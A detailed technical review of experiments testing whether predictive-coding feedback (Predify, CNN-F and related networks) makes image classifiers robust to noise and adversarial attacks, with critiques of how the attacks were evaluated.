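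Another test used poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data instead of the test input. With a quarter of CORA's links altered, predictive coding raised the accuracy of one design from 44.16% to 54.27%. A second design, which weights neighbours by attention, reached 49.68% with predictive coding, compared with a published 54.78% with backpropagation. If the training method itself produced robustness, it should have helped both designs on the same data.

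The recent evidence for images is thinner. Oliviers and colleagues argue that bidirectional predictive coding makes a network more robust to unfamiliar inputs. They searched for images to which their MNIST network assigned low energy, and found recognisable digits. The same search on a separately trained discriminative and generative pair produced noisier pictures, which scored 140.5 on a standard measure of distance from real digits, compared with 44.4 for the bidirectional network. This is encouraging, since an attacker could exploit meaningless images that have low energy. But the search started from random pixels, whereas an attacker needs only one misleading image close to a given digit. This network does iterate at test time, for 100 steps, so an attack on it would have to be end-to-end.

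Testing with only a single-step attack can make a network look much safer than it is. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) compares networks trained by brain-inspired local rules, though not by predictive coding. Their accuracy declined gradually under FGSM, a single-step attack, but one network's accuracy dropped sharply under 40-step PGD.

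Habibi and colleagues used backpropagation to pretrain their oscillator network to predict one altered view of an image from another, which is not predictive coding, although the network has "predictive" in its name. With this pretraining, its robust accuracy rose from 64.98% to 76.63%, though the doubts about gradient masking described above apply to this result. The same pretraining gave an ordinary ResNet almost no robustness. The attack on the oscillator network had full access to it, including its iterations, so it was a stricter test than any of the attacks on the repair network.

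*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues, 2024) also tested an end-to-end attack, on a closer relative of predictive coding. The models were small convolutional networks whose layers exchange signals in both directions until they settle. Like predictive coding, equilibrium propagation uses a local learning rule and an energy, but its energy is lower when neighbouring layers agree and contains no prediction errors. The team ran PGD through the settling process on CIFAR-10. The attack grew more effective as it covered more settling iterations, levelling off at about 70.

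Averaged over four attacks and all the budgets tested, accuracy was 58% for the settling network, 43% for the same kind of network trained by backpropagation, and 60% to 61% for adversarially trained ones. The backpropagation network scores so well without a defence because the averages include very weak attacks. Under PGD and AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks were clearly ahead, though the settling network kept its clean accuracy. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free search and gave similar results to PGD, which is fair evidence against gradient masking.

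## Tests on pretrained classifiers given feedback

The most direct way to test feedback is to compare a network with itself before and after the feedback iterations. Choksi and colleagues built their software package, Predify, around this comparison. It takes a pretrained classifier, freezes its weights and adds feedback connections from later layers to earlier ones. At iteration 0 the network gives the same labels as the original classifier, so any later change in a label comes from the iterations.

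### Adding feedback to a frozen network

Choksi and colleagues used VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, two standard classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They divided VGG16 into five blocks of layers and EfficientNetB0 into eight, then gave each block a feedback layer that reconstructs the activity of the block below. The lowest block's feedback layer reconstructs the image itself.

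Let $e_n$ be the activity of block $n$, with $e_0$ as the image, and let $d_n$ be the reconstruction of $e_n$ sent down from the block above. Training changed only the feedback layers, to minimise the reconstruction error

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\|e_n-d_n\|^2$$

after one pass up and one step down. It used no labels and no noisy or attacked images, and it took seven to eight hours on a single graphics processor. The iterations themselves played no part in training.

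At test time the image and all the weights stay fixed. In each iteration the blocks update in order from the bottom to the top:

$$e_n(t+1)=e_n(t)+\beta_n\Big[F_n\big(e_{n-1}(t+1)\big)-e_n(t)\Big]+\lambda_n\Big[d_n(t)-e_n(t)\Big]-\alpha_n\,g_n(t)$$

Here $F_n$ is the original block, and $g_n$ is the gradient, with respect to $e_n$, of the mean squared error in the block's prediction of the activity below it. The memory term is the previous activity $e_n(t)$, with a total weight of $1-\beta_n-\lambda_n$.

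| Term | Default weight | Effect on the block's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | $\beta=0.8$ | Pulls it towards what the original network computes from the block below |
| Feedback | $\lambda=0.1$ | Pulls it towards the prediction from the block above |
| Memory | 0.1 | Keeps part of the previous activity |
| Error correction | $\alpha=0.01$ | Changes it so that its own prediction of the block below improves |

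The error is an average over every value in the layer below (150,528 for an ImageNet picture), so its gradient is tiny. Predify therefore rescales the gradient so that $\alpha$ has a similar effect in every block.

Rao and Ballard's model has no feedforward term and sends only errors upwards. Choksi and colleagues added the term because it made training more stable, but it also limits how much the iterations can correct. In the lowest block, $F_1(x)$ is the same at every iteration because the image does not change. Leaving aside the small error-correction term, the block settles at

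$$e_1=\frac{0.8\,F_1(x)+0.1\,d_1}{0.9}$$

which is eight parts first-pass activity to one part prediction. Whatever an attacker does to the first pass in this block mostly remains, however long the network runs.

In the two-pixel network from earlier, which has no layer above to supply feedback, the same rule becomes

$$r_{t+1}=\beta\,v\cdot x+(1-\beta)\,r_t+\alpha\,w\cdot(x-w\,r_t)$$

Pure error correction raised the reading of the attacked image $(0.7,-0.3)$ from 0.1 to 0.7. With Predify's default weights, the reading settles at about 0.11, below the 0.5 needed for the correct label. Increasing $\alpha$ alone cannot fix this, because the reading would pass 0.5 only if $\alpha$ exceeded 1.6, and the iterations stop converging at 1.2. If $\beta$ is 0.2 instead of 0.8, any $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 1.8 corrects the mistake.

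### Noise and common corruptions

Choksi and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet's validation images and compared accuracy at iterations 0 and 15:

| Noise level (standard deviation) | VGG16, iteration 0 | VGG16, iteration 15 | EfficientNetB0, iteration 0 | EfficientNetB0, iteration 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
| 0.5 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
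| 0.75 | 16.69% | 18.46% | 37.11% | 41.05% |
| 1.0 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

Feedback raised VGG16's accuracy by one and a half to three points at every noise level. EfficientNetB0 gained more under heavy noise but lost accuracy at level 0.5 and on clean images. Even level 0.5 noise changes pixels much more than a typical attack does. Judged only by the size of the change, an attacked image is therefore closer to a clean image, where feedback lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy.

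The gains in accuracy did not match how much feedback cleaned up the image, although this cleaning is the usual explanation for such gains. The reconstructions moved closer to the clean image with each iteration, even though the feedback layers had never seen noise in training. But at noise level 1.0, the reconstruction's mean squared distance from the clean image fell by 6% in VGG16 (from 0.898 to 0.842), which gained 1.46 points of accuracy, and by less than 1% in EfficientNetB0 (from 0.486 to 0.482), which gained 6.56 points. The activities inside the network may matter more. In every block of both networks, the response to a noisy image moved closer to the response to the clean version.

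On ImageNet-C, the default weights reduced errors for several kinds of added noise but did not improve the average over all 19 corruptions. The average improved only after the team tuned the weights on images with Gaussian noise of level 0.5. For VGG16, tuning raised the prediction's share of the settled activity from one ninth to one fifth in the lowest three blocks, again ignoring error correction. The tuned weights also helped with corruptions not used for tuning, which is better evidence of robustness than a gain on Gaussian noise alone.

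The team also added feedback to a version of EfficientNetB0 that already resisted corruption, and its average performance on corrupted images improved further. Feedback may therefore add to the benefits of other methods, but this experiment measured only corruption, so it is unknown whether the same holds for attacks.

Some later work on these networks calls noisy images "adversarial". For example, *Predictive coding explains asymmetric connectivity in the brain* describes a network that finds places to grasp an object, and tests it on "adversarial images" made by adding Gaussian noise to pictures. Fifteen iterations improved the network's accuracy on these images and slightly reduced it on clean ones, much as in Predify. The noise was not designed to fool the network, so the result is not evidence about attacks.

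### Attacks on the Predify networks

For each network, Choksi and colleagues attacked 1,000 images that it classified correctly at every iteration. All the attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker picks a wrong label in advance and succeeds only if the network gives that label. Each image kept the same target at every iteration.

| Attack | Norm | Network | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | $L_\infty$ | Both | 1,000 |
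| PGD with a random start | $L_2$ | EfficientNetB0 | 1,000 |
| HopSkipJump | $L_\infty$ | EfficientNetB0 | 100 |

On average, the attacks succeeded less often as the number of iterations grew, although the trend reversed at some perturbation budgets. The effect was small, and at later iterations the attacker needed only a slightly larger perturbation to succeed as often. The team's main comparison shows budgets near the steepest part of each curve of success rate against budget, where a small shift in the curve changes the success rate most.

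An earlier workshop version of the work, *Brain-Inspired Predictive Coding Dynamics Improve the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Choksi et al., 2020), reported better robustness against "a suite of adversarial attacks". In the full paper, Choksi and colleagues describe their networks as "far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses", which they attribute to using no adversarial training and no tuning for each attack.

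The choice of images makes sense for comparing iterations, since it keeps ordinary changes in accuracy from being mistaken for changes in robustness. But it also excludes every image that went from right to wrong without any attack. For EfficientNetB0, these were at least 1.94% of all validation images, since its clean accuracy fell by 1.94 points over 15 iterations. A drop in targeted success also does not necessarily mean a gain in robust accuracy. With 1,000 classes, an attack aimed at "truck" may leave the network classifying a picture of a cat as "bus", which counts as a failed attack even though the network is wrong. If feedback disturbs a perturbation just enough to miss its target, the success rate falls without any improvement in accuracy.

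Choksi and colleagues do not say whether the attacks' gradients passed through all the iterations, so it is unclear whether BIM and PGD were first-pass or end-to-end attacks. They kept the same target at every iteration, which suggests that they ran a separate attack for each one. However, an end-to-end attack requires unrolling the network, which they avoided during training because 5 or 10 iterations of VGG16 would have required a lot of computation.

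The HopSkipJump attack uses only the network's labels, so its result does not depend on gradients. It showed the same general trend as the other attacks, which is some evidence that missing gradients do not explain the whole effect. However, the test used 100 images, so each image accounts for one percentage point, and a label-only search may stop well short of the worst perturbation.

An end-to-end attack on these networks should not be very difficult. Each block takes its feedforward input from the block below after that block has updated, so a single iteration contains a complete path from the pixels to the label. The gradient along this path is multiplied by 0.8 at each block, so 33% of it remains after VGG16's five blocks and 17% after EfficientNetB0's eight. PGD's steps don't depend on the gradient's overall size, so even an attacker who differentiates only through the last iteration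 should get a useful direction. Software that treats the error-correction step as a constant would weaken the attack only a little, because $\alpha$ is small.

If the attacks covered every iteration, feedback provided a small but real improvement. The result is worse for the defence if they covered only the first pass, because the perturbations were then designed without regard to the feedback, yet most of those that fooled the original classifier still fooled the network after its iterations. This is unsurprising given the eight-to-one balance in the lowest block, since the settled activity is mostly what the original classifier would have computed.

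### Which of the four terms helps

Feedback has little weight in Predify's default settings, so a larger weight might work better. Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*. They froze all the connection weights in a network and optimised only the coefficients that balance the four terms, to minimise the average classification loss over the iterations. They did this separately for each type and level of noise.

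The tests used three networks: a small one with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and an EfficientNetB0 on ImageNet. In all three, the best coefficients for feedback and error correction rose with the noise level. This makes sense because noisier images are less reliable, so the network should depend more on its predictions and less on the pixels.

The location of the feedback also mattered. Using the same coefficients for every block of ResNet18 gave a consistent but marginal gain over the original network, while using separate coefficients for each block raised accuracy by about 6% at the most severe corruption level. EfficientNetB0 gained more than 20% under the heaviest Gaussian noise and more than 15% under the heaviest salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces random pixels with black or white. The optimiser assigned the most feedback to one of the lower blocks,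 usually the second, and almost none to the top ones.

These gains are much larger than Predify's, but Alamia and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the same type and level of noise that they then tested, an advantage a defender would lack. With ResNets, Choksi and colleagues found it difficult to choose a single set of coefficients that worked for all types of noise. A defender who doesn't know what has happened to an image has to make that choice in advance or estimate the noise first. An attacker's perturbation is faint, so a defender who estimated the noise level would probably choose settings with little feedback.

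The feedback networks had the same advantage in a comparison with larger networks. To check that feedback does more than add parameters, Alamia and colleagues trained four feedforward versions of the small network, three of them with larger filters, more features or more layers. The feedback networks did better on noisy images throughout. But the feedforward networks had been trained only on clean images, whereas the feedback networks' coefficients had been fitted to noise. Three or four coefficients can't hold much information about noise, but they can make a network rely less on the input pixels.

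An ablation is more convincing because the versions with and without the feedback term both had their coefficients fitted to noise. Removing the term lowered the small network's accuracy at high noise levels, particularly for Gaussian noise. The team also found that networks resisted noise better when their feedback connections were trained to reconstruct lower layers than when they were trained to improve classification.

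For the adversarial test, Alamia and colleagues set the coefficients by hand and used only the small network. They unrolled every version for ten iterations, ran targeted PGD and BIM under the $L_\infty$ norm, and recorded the median perturbation needed to fool each one:

| Feedforward | Feedback | Memory | Error correction | Median perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Baseline |
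| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 or 2 | Similar to the baseline |
| About 0.3 | 0.33 or 0.5 | 0.33 or 0.2 | 0 | Larger |
| About 0.3 | 0.33 or 0.5 | 0.33 or 0.2 | 1 | Larger than the baseline, but slightly smaller than without error correction |

Top-down feedback made the network harder to fool, but error correction did not. This result does not fit well with the usual account of predictive coding, in which the network recovers from an attack by reducing its prediction errors. Alamia and colleagues suggest that the errors emphasise the perturbation because the feedback connections never learned to account for it.

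The second row is weak evidence, however. With a feedforward weight of 1 and no memory, each iteration restarts from the original network's output and applies one correction, so the corrections cannot build up as they do in Rao and Ballard's model. In the two-pixel network with $\alpha=1$, the reading of the attacked image jumps between 0.1 and 0.7 and is back at 0.1 after ten iterations. The last row is more informative because those networks have memory, and error correction made their results slightly worse.

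This result looks clearer than Predify's, perhaps because the feedback weight is larger. By the same calculation as before, the prediction makes up half of a settled block's activity when the coefficients are 0.33 and about 60% when the feedback coefficient is 0.5, compared with a ninth in Predify's default settings. The two experiments also differ in data and network size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

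The networks were unrolled before the attack, which suggests that the gradients passed through all ten iterations and that the test was end-to-end. If the software had treated the error-correction gradient as a constant, the attack would probably have been weaker against networks that use error correction, making them look more robust. They looked less robust, so this fault is unlikely to explain the pattern.

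A median perturbation can't be converted into robust accuracy at 8/255, so the result can't be compared with the 74% to 75% that adversarial training achieves. Without the clean accuracy of each hand-set network, it is also hard to judge how much accuracy was lost in exchange for the extra robustness. All the attacks used gradients. A search without gradients would have been a useful check, because averaging over feedback and memory might make gradients less informative. The journal version, *On the role of feedback in image recognition* (Alamia, Mozafari and colleagues, 2022), adds a mention of adversarial attacks to its full title, but its abstract describes only the results on noise.

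### Looking inside the iterations

If feedback works by directing the network to the right evidence, the parts of the picture that drive its decision should change over the iterations. Choksi, Zalaffi and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the impact of brain-inspired predictive coding dynamics*, looked for this change in the Predify version of VGG16. At each iteration, they used Grad-CAM to make a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the score of the correct class. They then measured how well the map overlapped with an outline of the object, where a score of 1 is a perfect match.

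On 2,000 images, the average overlap started at about 0.30, rose by at most about 0.01 over a few iterations and then declined. The team suggests that the coefficients may have been poorly tuned or that the network had not yet settled. With heavy Gaussian noise, the maps improved over the iterations, and larger feedforward and feedback coefficients helped. With light noise, the iterations made little difference.

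They also switched on feedback in one block at a time, and the lower blocks benefited most. This agrees with the coefficients from Alamia's optimiser, although the two groups measured different things. The 2025 experiments did not include attacks, and the team acknowledges that Grad-CAM has known limitations. Running the same analysis on attacked images would be informative. A successful correction should bring the map for the correct class back towards the object, and a failed one might strengthen the map for the attacker's class.

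A comparison with human brain activity also found that the effect of iteration depends on the block. In *Predictive Coding inspired convolutional networks can capture the neural dynamics*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2026) used the same VGG16 network to predict EEG recordings from 34 people looking at pictures. The pictures included 121 difficult ones in which objects were partly hidden, deformed or incomplete. With a feedback coefficient of 0.5, predictions from the lower three blocks generally improved over the iterations, while those from the top two improved little or got worse.

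The classifier's label comes from the top of the network, so an improvement lower down helps classification only if it carries through to the top. Guo and colleagues did not test robustness, and a closer match to the brain does not measure it. Their result does give some support to the biological motivation for Predify, at least for objects that are hard to see.

### An earlier network and its weak baseline

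Predify's frozen design avoids a problem that Choksi and colleagues found in the closest earlier network, which Haiguang Wen and colleagues published in 2018. Wen's team trained the upward and downward connections together, solely to produce the correct label at the last iteration. On CIFAR-100, accuracy appeared to rise from about 60% without feedback to more than 70% after six iterations.

Choksi and colleagues reran the published code and found that much of this gain came from a poorly trained baseline. With small changes to the learning rate, the feedforward network reached 70%, a few points below the network with feedback. When they also added normalisation layers, which keep activities within a steady range, the feedforward network averaged 72% over six runs and matched the feedback network. The same layers did not improve the feedback network by a similar amount. Choksi's team had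 an interest in this outcome because it was proposing a rival design, but a baseline that gains ten points from minor adjustments was clearly too weak.

The rise with iterations was also misleading. Its seven points came from seven networks, each trained for a different number of iterations and tested only at that number. When Choksi and colleagues followed one network through its iterations, its accuracy started at chance and stayed below the improved baseline until the last one. Its total prediction error grew exponentially, whereas predictive coding should reduce it. The iterations seem to have worked like extra layers in an ordinary deep network, where intermediate activity need not give meaningful classifications.

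A network whose first pass fails on clean images has no usable first guess for feedback to correct, and attacking that pass would show little. Choksi and colleagues tried to give such a network a usable first guess by training it to classify correctly at every iteration. The resulting network performed well from the start, but further iterations hardly improved its accuracy.

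## Tests on a network trained together with its feedback

Wen's network learned its upward and downward connections together, and its first pass could not classify. Huang and colleagues also trained both sets of connections together in their CNN-F ("convolutional neural network with feedback"), but they applied the classification loss at every iteration, so the first pass could still classify. They proved a theorem about what CNN-F computes and ran first-pass and end-to-end attacks on the network.

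CNN-F uses the same weights for feedback as for its forward pass, but in reverse. It has no more weights than the plain baseline network, so extra parameters cannot explain its results.

### Generating an image from a label

The downward half comes from Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian Perspective of Convolutional Neural Networks through a Deconvolutional Generative Model*. They wanted a model of how images arise for which an ordinary convolutional network would be the right method of inference. This is difficult because such a network discards information on the way up. A ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero, and max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch, without recording its position. Many images therefore lead to the same label, and the label alone is not enough to generate any one of them.

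To make up for the lost information, the model has hidden on–off switches $z$, one for each value in each layer. Generation starts from a template for the chosen class and works down:

$$g(\ell-1)=W(\ell)^\top\big(z(\ell)\odot g(\ell)\big)$$

Here $g(\ell)$ is the generated activity at layer $\ell$ and $W(\ell)$ contains the upward weights. A value contributes to the layer below only if its switch is 1, which happens with probability $1/(1+e^{-b\,g})$, where $b$ is the layer's bias. At the bottom, the model adds Gaussian noise to the pixels. A network classifies an image by running this process backwards and inferring the switches. The ReLU units determine whether a feature is present, and pooling determines where in the patch it is.

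Nguyen and colleagues warn that their model may generate poor pictures because its training does not reward good ones. CNN-F's training adds a reconstruction loss to encourage better pictures.

The feedback in CNN-F can reconstruct features $h$, which the first few layers compute from the image, instead of pixels. In the CIFAR-10 version, these features lie several blocks of layers above the pixels. The network runs those blocks only once, so the feedback never corrects what a perturbation does inside them.

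### Making the label, switches and features agree

Huang and colleagues call a label, a set of switches and a set of features self-consistent if each is the most probable choice given the other two:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y p(y\mid\hat h,\hat z),\qquad \hat h=\arg\max_h p(h\mid\hat y,\hat z),\qquad \hat z=\arg\max_z p(z\mid\hat h,\hat y)$$

The network searches for such a combination by updating them in turn:

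1. It encodes the image as $h_0$ and runs the rest of an ordinary classifier, which gives a score for each class and a first setting of the switches.
2. It sends the class scores down through the switches to generate features $g$.
3. It updates the features using $g$ and runs the upward pass from there, which gives new scores and switches.
4. It repeats the second and third steps.

In the basic algorithm, the generated features simply replace the old ones. The adversarially trained networks use a gentler rule, the online update:

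$$h_{t+1}=h_t+\eta\,(g_t-h_t)$$

With the step size of 0.1 that the team used, the features after two iterations are

$$h_2=0.81\,h_0+0.09\,g_0+0.10\,g_1$$

so 81% of the weight is still on the features that the attacked image produced.

This rule works like the feedback term in Predify, but CNN-F has nothing like Rao and Ballard's error correction. Alamia and colleagues found that their own network benefited from feedback but not from error correction, and they cite CNN-F as supporting evidence.

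Feedback also changes how the upward pass works, through two operators, AdaReLU and AdaPool. For a feedforward value $f$ and a feedback value $g$ at the same position,

$$\sigma_{\text{AdaReLU}}(f)=\begin{cases}\max(f,0)&\text{if }g\ge0\\ \max(-f,0)&\text{if }g<0\end{cases}$$

A value passes only if its sign matches the sign of the feedback:

| Feedforward value | Feedback value | Ordinary ReLU | AdaReLU |
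|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |

AdaPool takes the largest value in a patch if the feedback is positive or zero, and the smallest if the feedback is negative. From a patch containing 0.2, 0.9, −0.7 and 0.1, it returns 0.9 in the first case and −0.7 in the second.

A wrong answer can also be self-consistent. If the first pass strongly favours "truck", the feedback generates truck-like features and the operators pass on the values that agree with them, so the next pass may favour "truck" again. CNN-F reduces this risk by sending down the scores of all the classes, not just the winning label. When "truck" is barely ahead of "cat", the generated features are a mixture of both, and the rest of the evidence can determine which class wins. This helps less against PGD, which keeps raising the loss after the label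 has changed and so tends to leave the wrong class well ahead.

### What the theorem proves

Let $v$ be the class scores of a network that uses AdaReLU and AdaPool. The theorem states that $\text{softmax}(v)$, the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, equals $p(y\mid x,z)$, the generative model's own probability for each label given the image and the switches. It assumes that three quantities are constant:

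- the $L_2$ norm of the generated image, whatever the label and switches;
- the prior probability of each label;
- the sum $\sum_z e^{\eta(y,z)}$ for each label, where $\eta(y,z)=\sum_\ell\langle b(\ell),\,z(\ell)\odot g(\ell)\rangle$ determines how probable each setting of the switches is.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule. With $g(0)$ as the generated image,

$$\log p(y\mid x,z)=-\frac{\|x-g(0)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log p(z\mid y)+\log p(y)+\text{const}$$

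Expanding the square gives $\|x\|^2$, $\|g(0)\|^2$ and the product $g(0)^\top x$. The first term is the same for every label, and the first assumption makes the second constant. The other assumptions remove the prior and the normalising factor in $p(z\mid y)$. With $\sigma=1$, this leaves $g(0)^\top x+\eta(y,z)$. Moving each transposed weight matrix in $g(0)$ across the product, so that it acts on the image, turns this expression into the upward network's score for label $y$.

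A conference reviewer of the paper by Huang and colleagues complained that the theorem was not rigorously stated. The proof includes a scaling constant until almost the end and then omits it, so strictly it establishes the probabilities only up to a common rescaling of the scores. This doesn't affect the ranking of the labels. Nothing in an ordinary network ensures that the first assumption holds, so the team divides each layer's activity by its $L_2$ norm to bring CNN-F closer to satisfying it.

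The theorem does not limit how much the probabilities change when someone alters the image. In the simplest case there are two classes, no hidden layers and no switches. Suppose every "cat" is a CIFAR-sized picture 0.02 above mid-grey at all 3,072 values and every "truck" is 0.02 below, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25 added to each image. Measured from mid-grey, the two templates have equal norms, so the assumptions hold. A classifier that computes the exact label probabilities misclassifies about five clean images in a million. But if an attacker lowers every value of each cat by 8/255, or 0.031, the classifier misclassifies 99.4% of the cats. The assumptions don't require the classes to be further apart than the attacker can move an image.

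Nguyen and colleagues showed that ordinary convolutional networks also carry out inference in this kind of generative model, but those networks are extremely easy to fool. So if CNN-F is more robust, the reason must be its training or its iterations. The theorem also assumes the switches are given, whereas the network infers them from the attacked image. It chooses the best switches for one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, so it may settle on a combination that is only locally the best.

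### Standard training on Fashion-MNIST

For the first tests, Huang and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones on clean Fashion-MNIST images. They attacked it with FGSM and 40-step PGD and averaged the results over five training runs. CNN-F kept considerably higher accuracy than the plain network.

When the team trained separate networks with different numbers of iterations, those with more had higher robust accuracy. They then took a network trained with five iterations and varied the number it ran at test time. Accuracy under 40-step PGD again rose with more iterations, and the gains were larger at higher perturbation budgets. The second experiment better isolates the effect of the iterations because the weights stayed the same, and the perturbations did not need to change either, since the attack depends only on the first pass.

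The best number of iterations was higher for stronger attacks and larger budgets, and clean images did best with only a few. The team suggests that a future network could set the number for each image. The network would have to detect from the image whether an attack had taken place, and an attacker could try to manipulate that detection too.

Five iterations were enough for the class scores and reconstructions to settle, and they settled faster for clean images than for attacked ones. *Deep Feedback Models* (2025) describes a newer network that uses exponential decay to make its activities converge. Removing the decay lowered its accuracy on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 42.5% to 40.1%. These networks consistently did better than feedforward versions on noisy images.

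The main results for CNN-F on Fashion-MNIST all come from first-pass attacks, which makes the comparison with the plain network uneven. The plain network has only one pass, so the attacker targets the output that determines its label, whereas CNN-F revises the targeted output before settling on a label. Each iteration can move the final output further from the one the attacker targeted, so accuracy might rise with more iterations even if an attack on the fifth iteration would work just as well.

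The team's end-to-end attack, which used BPDA for AdaReLU and AdaPool, was weaker than their first-pass attack. They attributed this to the approximate gradients and the depth of the unrolled network. They were right to report the first-pass results in the main text, but both attacks may have been much weaker than the worst case.

The exact gradient of AdaReLU can miss jumps in its output. If a feedforward value is 0.5 and the feedback falls from 0.01 to −0.01, the output drops from 0.5 to 0, but the derivative with respect to the feedback is zero on both sides of the jump. A perturbation that flips the sign of many small feedback values could change the network's answer, and an attacker would have to find it with a smooth substitute for AdaReLU or a search that doesn't use gradients.

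Another conference reviewer objected that it was hard to tell whether the robustness came from feedback or from poorer classification, and asked whether another form of regularisation could achieve the same. CNN-F lost accuracy on clean images in some tests. For example, a version based on VGG16 was 4.43 points less accurate on ImageNet than the plain network. A third reviewer asked whether the baseline used the same normalisation as CNN-F, and the team replied that it did.

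Fashion-MNIST is also a poor guide to photographs, as the contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the tests by Fetaya and colleagues suggests.

### Does feedback restore the picture?

Huang and colleagues took a two-dimensional slice through the space of Fashion-MNIST images, centred on one validation image, and plotted arrows showing the direction in which feedback moved points on the slice. The arrows led across decision boundaries towards the original image, as they should if feedback undoes distortion. But the full space has 784 dimensions, and an attacker searches all of them for a direction in which feedback fails.

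They also made Grad-CAM heat maps for attacked images, all of which had wrong labels that feedback corrected. At first the maps covered the whole object or even the whole picture, and after feedback they focused on particular features. The same happened with clean, blurred and noisy images, so the change is not specific to attacks. If the maps also narrowed for attacked images that feedback failed to correct, the narrowing would not explain why feedback sometimes works.

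One reviewer found these experiments very hard to interpret and asked for a version that could prove the claim wrong. A suitable test would measure the distance between the features of each attacked image and those of its clean original, before and after feedback, over a whole test set. It should use end-to-end attacks as well as first-pass ones, because feedback is most likely to restore an image when the attacker has ignored the feedback.

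### Adversarial training

CNN-F can also learn from attacked images. Its adversarial training combines a classification loss on attacked images, a lightly weighted one on clean images, and a reconstruction loss. The reconstruction loss compares the features that feedback generates from an attacked image with those of the clean original, so it directly trains the network to undo perturbations.

On Fashion-MNIST, a CNN-F trained on FGSM images withstood 40-step PGD better than a plain network. When the team trained with PGD at a budget of 0.3, CNN-F also lost less accuracy as the budget grew. These tests used first-pass attacks. In a later evaluation with several kinds of attack, the lowest accuracy was 77.09% for the plain network and 79.55% for CNN-F when its outputs were averaged over the iterations to choose the label.

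The improvement was larger on CIFAR-10. The team trained a 40-layer WideResNet with 7-step PGD and ran two iterations of feedback. The results below are averages over three training runs at $L_\infty$ 8/255. The label comes from either the last iteration or the average over all iterations. For the plain network, the first-pass and end-to-end attacks are the same.

| Test | Plain network | CNN-F, last output | CNN-F, averaged output |
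|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| PGD, first-pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| PGD, end-to-end | 42.31% | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| SPSA, first-pass | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| SPSA, end-to-end | 66.61% | 51.46% | 58.83% |
| Transfer | – | 66.19% | 67.09% |
| Lowest under any attack | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |

The lowest accuracy rose from 42.31% to 48.90%, with almost no loss on clean images. The standard deviation over the three runs of CNN-F was 1.30 points, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the 6.6-point gain.

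It is less clear how much of the gain came from feedback at test time. CNN-F was trained with a reconstruction loss that the plain network lacked, and this loss may have improved the weights used in the first pass. One reviewer suggested giving the feedforward networks similar losses. The team replied that these losses act on feedback signals and have no feedforward equivalent. But a plain network can be trained with a penalty for differences between its features for attacked and clean images, and this would have been a fairer baseline. Running the trained CNN-F with its feedback switched off would also have helped separate the two effects. Feedback changes the features rather little with a step size of 0.1 and only two iterations, so it is plausible that the weights contributed to the gain.

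A robust accuracy of 48.90% is modest for adversarial training. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel surveyed had a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% at the same budget. Some of them are much larger than CNN-F, which has a width factor of 2, while the leading network on RobustBench has 16. But the surveyed models' figures come from AutoAttack, which is much stronger than the PGD attack on CNN-F. The PGD attack took only seven steps, the same number as in training and far too few for this budget.

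### A better-informed attack that does less damage

With averaged outputs, CNN-F had 55.02% accuracy under the end-to-end attack and 48.72% under the first-pass attack. The end-to-end attack fooled the network on fewer images even though it could use the feedback as well as everything available to the first-pass attack. On at least 6.3% of the test images, the first-pass attack found a perturbation that worked and the end-to-end attack did not, so the 55.02% partly reflects the end-to-end attack's failure to find perturbations that exist.

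In some of the team's ablations the gap was much wider. They varied the layer that feedback reconstructs and the weight of the classification loss on clean images:

| CNN-F with averaged outputs | Clean accuracy | First-pass PGD | End-to-end PGD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version (fifth block, clean weight 0.05) | 80.27% | 48.72% | 55.02% | 6.3 |
| Reconstructs the fourth block | 80.07% | 47.03% | 63.59% | 16.6 |
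| Reconstructs the third block | 79.89% | 45.61% | 67.44% | 21.8 |
| Clean weight 0.1 | 80.06% | 46.77% | 63.43% | 16.7 |
| Clean weight 0.5 | 83.15% | 44.60% | 68.76% | 24.2 |

(The paper describes the networks in the clean-weight comparison as trained with one iteration, but its results for a weight of 0.05 are identical to those of the two-iteration network, so the number is uncertain.)

For the network that reconstructs the third block, the end-to-end attack failed to find working perturbations that exist for at least 22 of every 100 images. The networks rank in nearly opposite orders under the two attacks. A developer who judged these five versions by the end-to-end attack would choose the one with a clean weight of 0.5, which is the least robust of the five under the first-pass attack. Its accuracy under that attack is 44.60%, only 2.3 points above the plain network's, although its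 clean accuracy is 4 points higher.

The end-to-end results also varied widely between training runs. With a clean weight of 0.1, their standard deviation over three runs was 7.8 points for averaged outputs and 9.2 for the last output, compared with less than 2 for the first-pass attack. Networks trained in the same way probably don't differ that much in actual robustness, so a more likely explanation is that the attack's gradients were more useful on some runs than on others.

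Averaging the outputs should have made the end-to-end attack easier. If the average includes the first-pass scores, its gradient includes the first-pass gradient as a term. An attacker could follow that term alone and do as much damage as the first-pass attack. The terms from later iterations, which pass through the approximated operators, must have steered the attack away from perturbations that worked.

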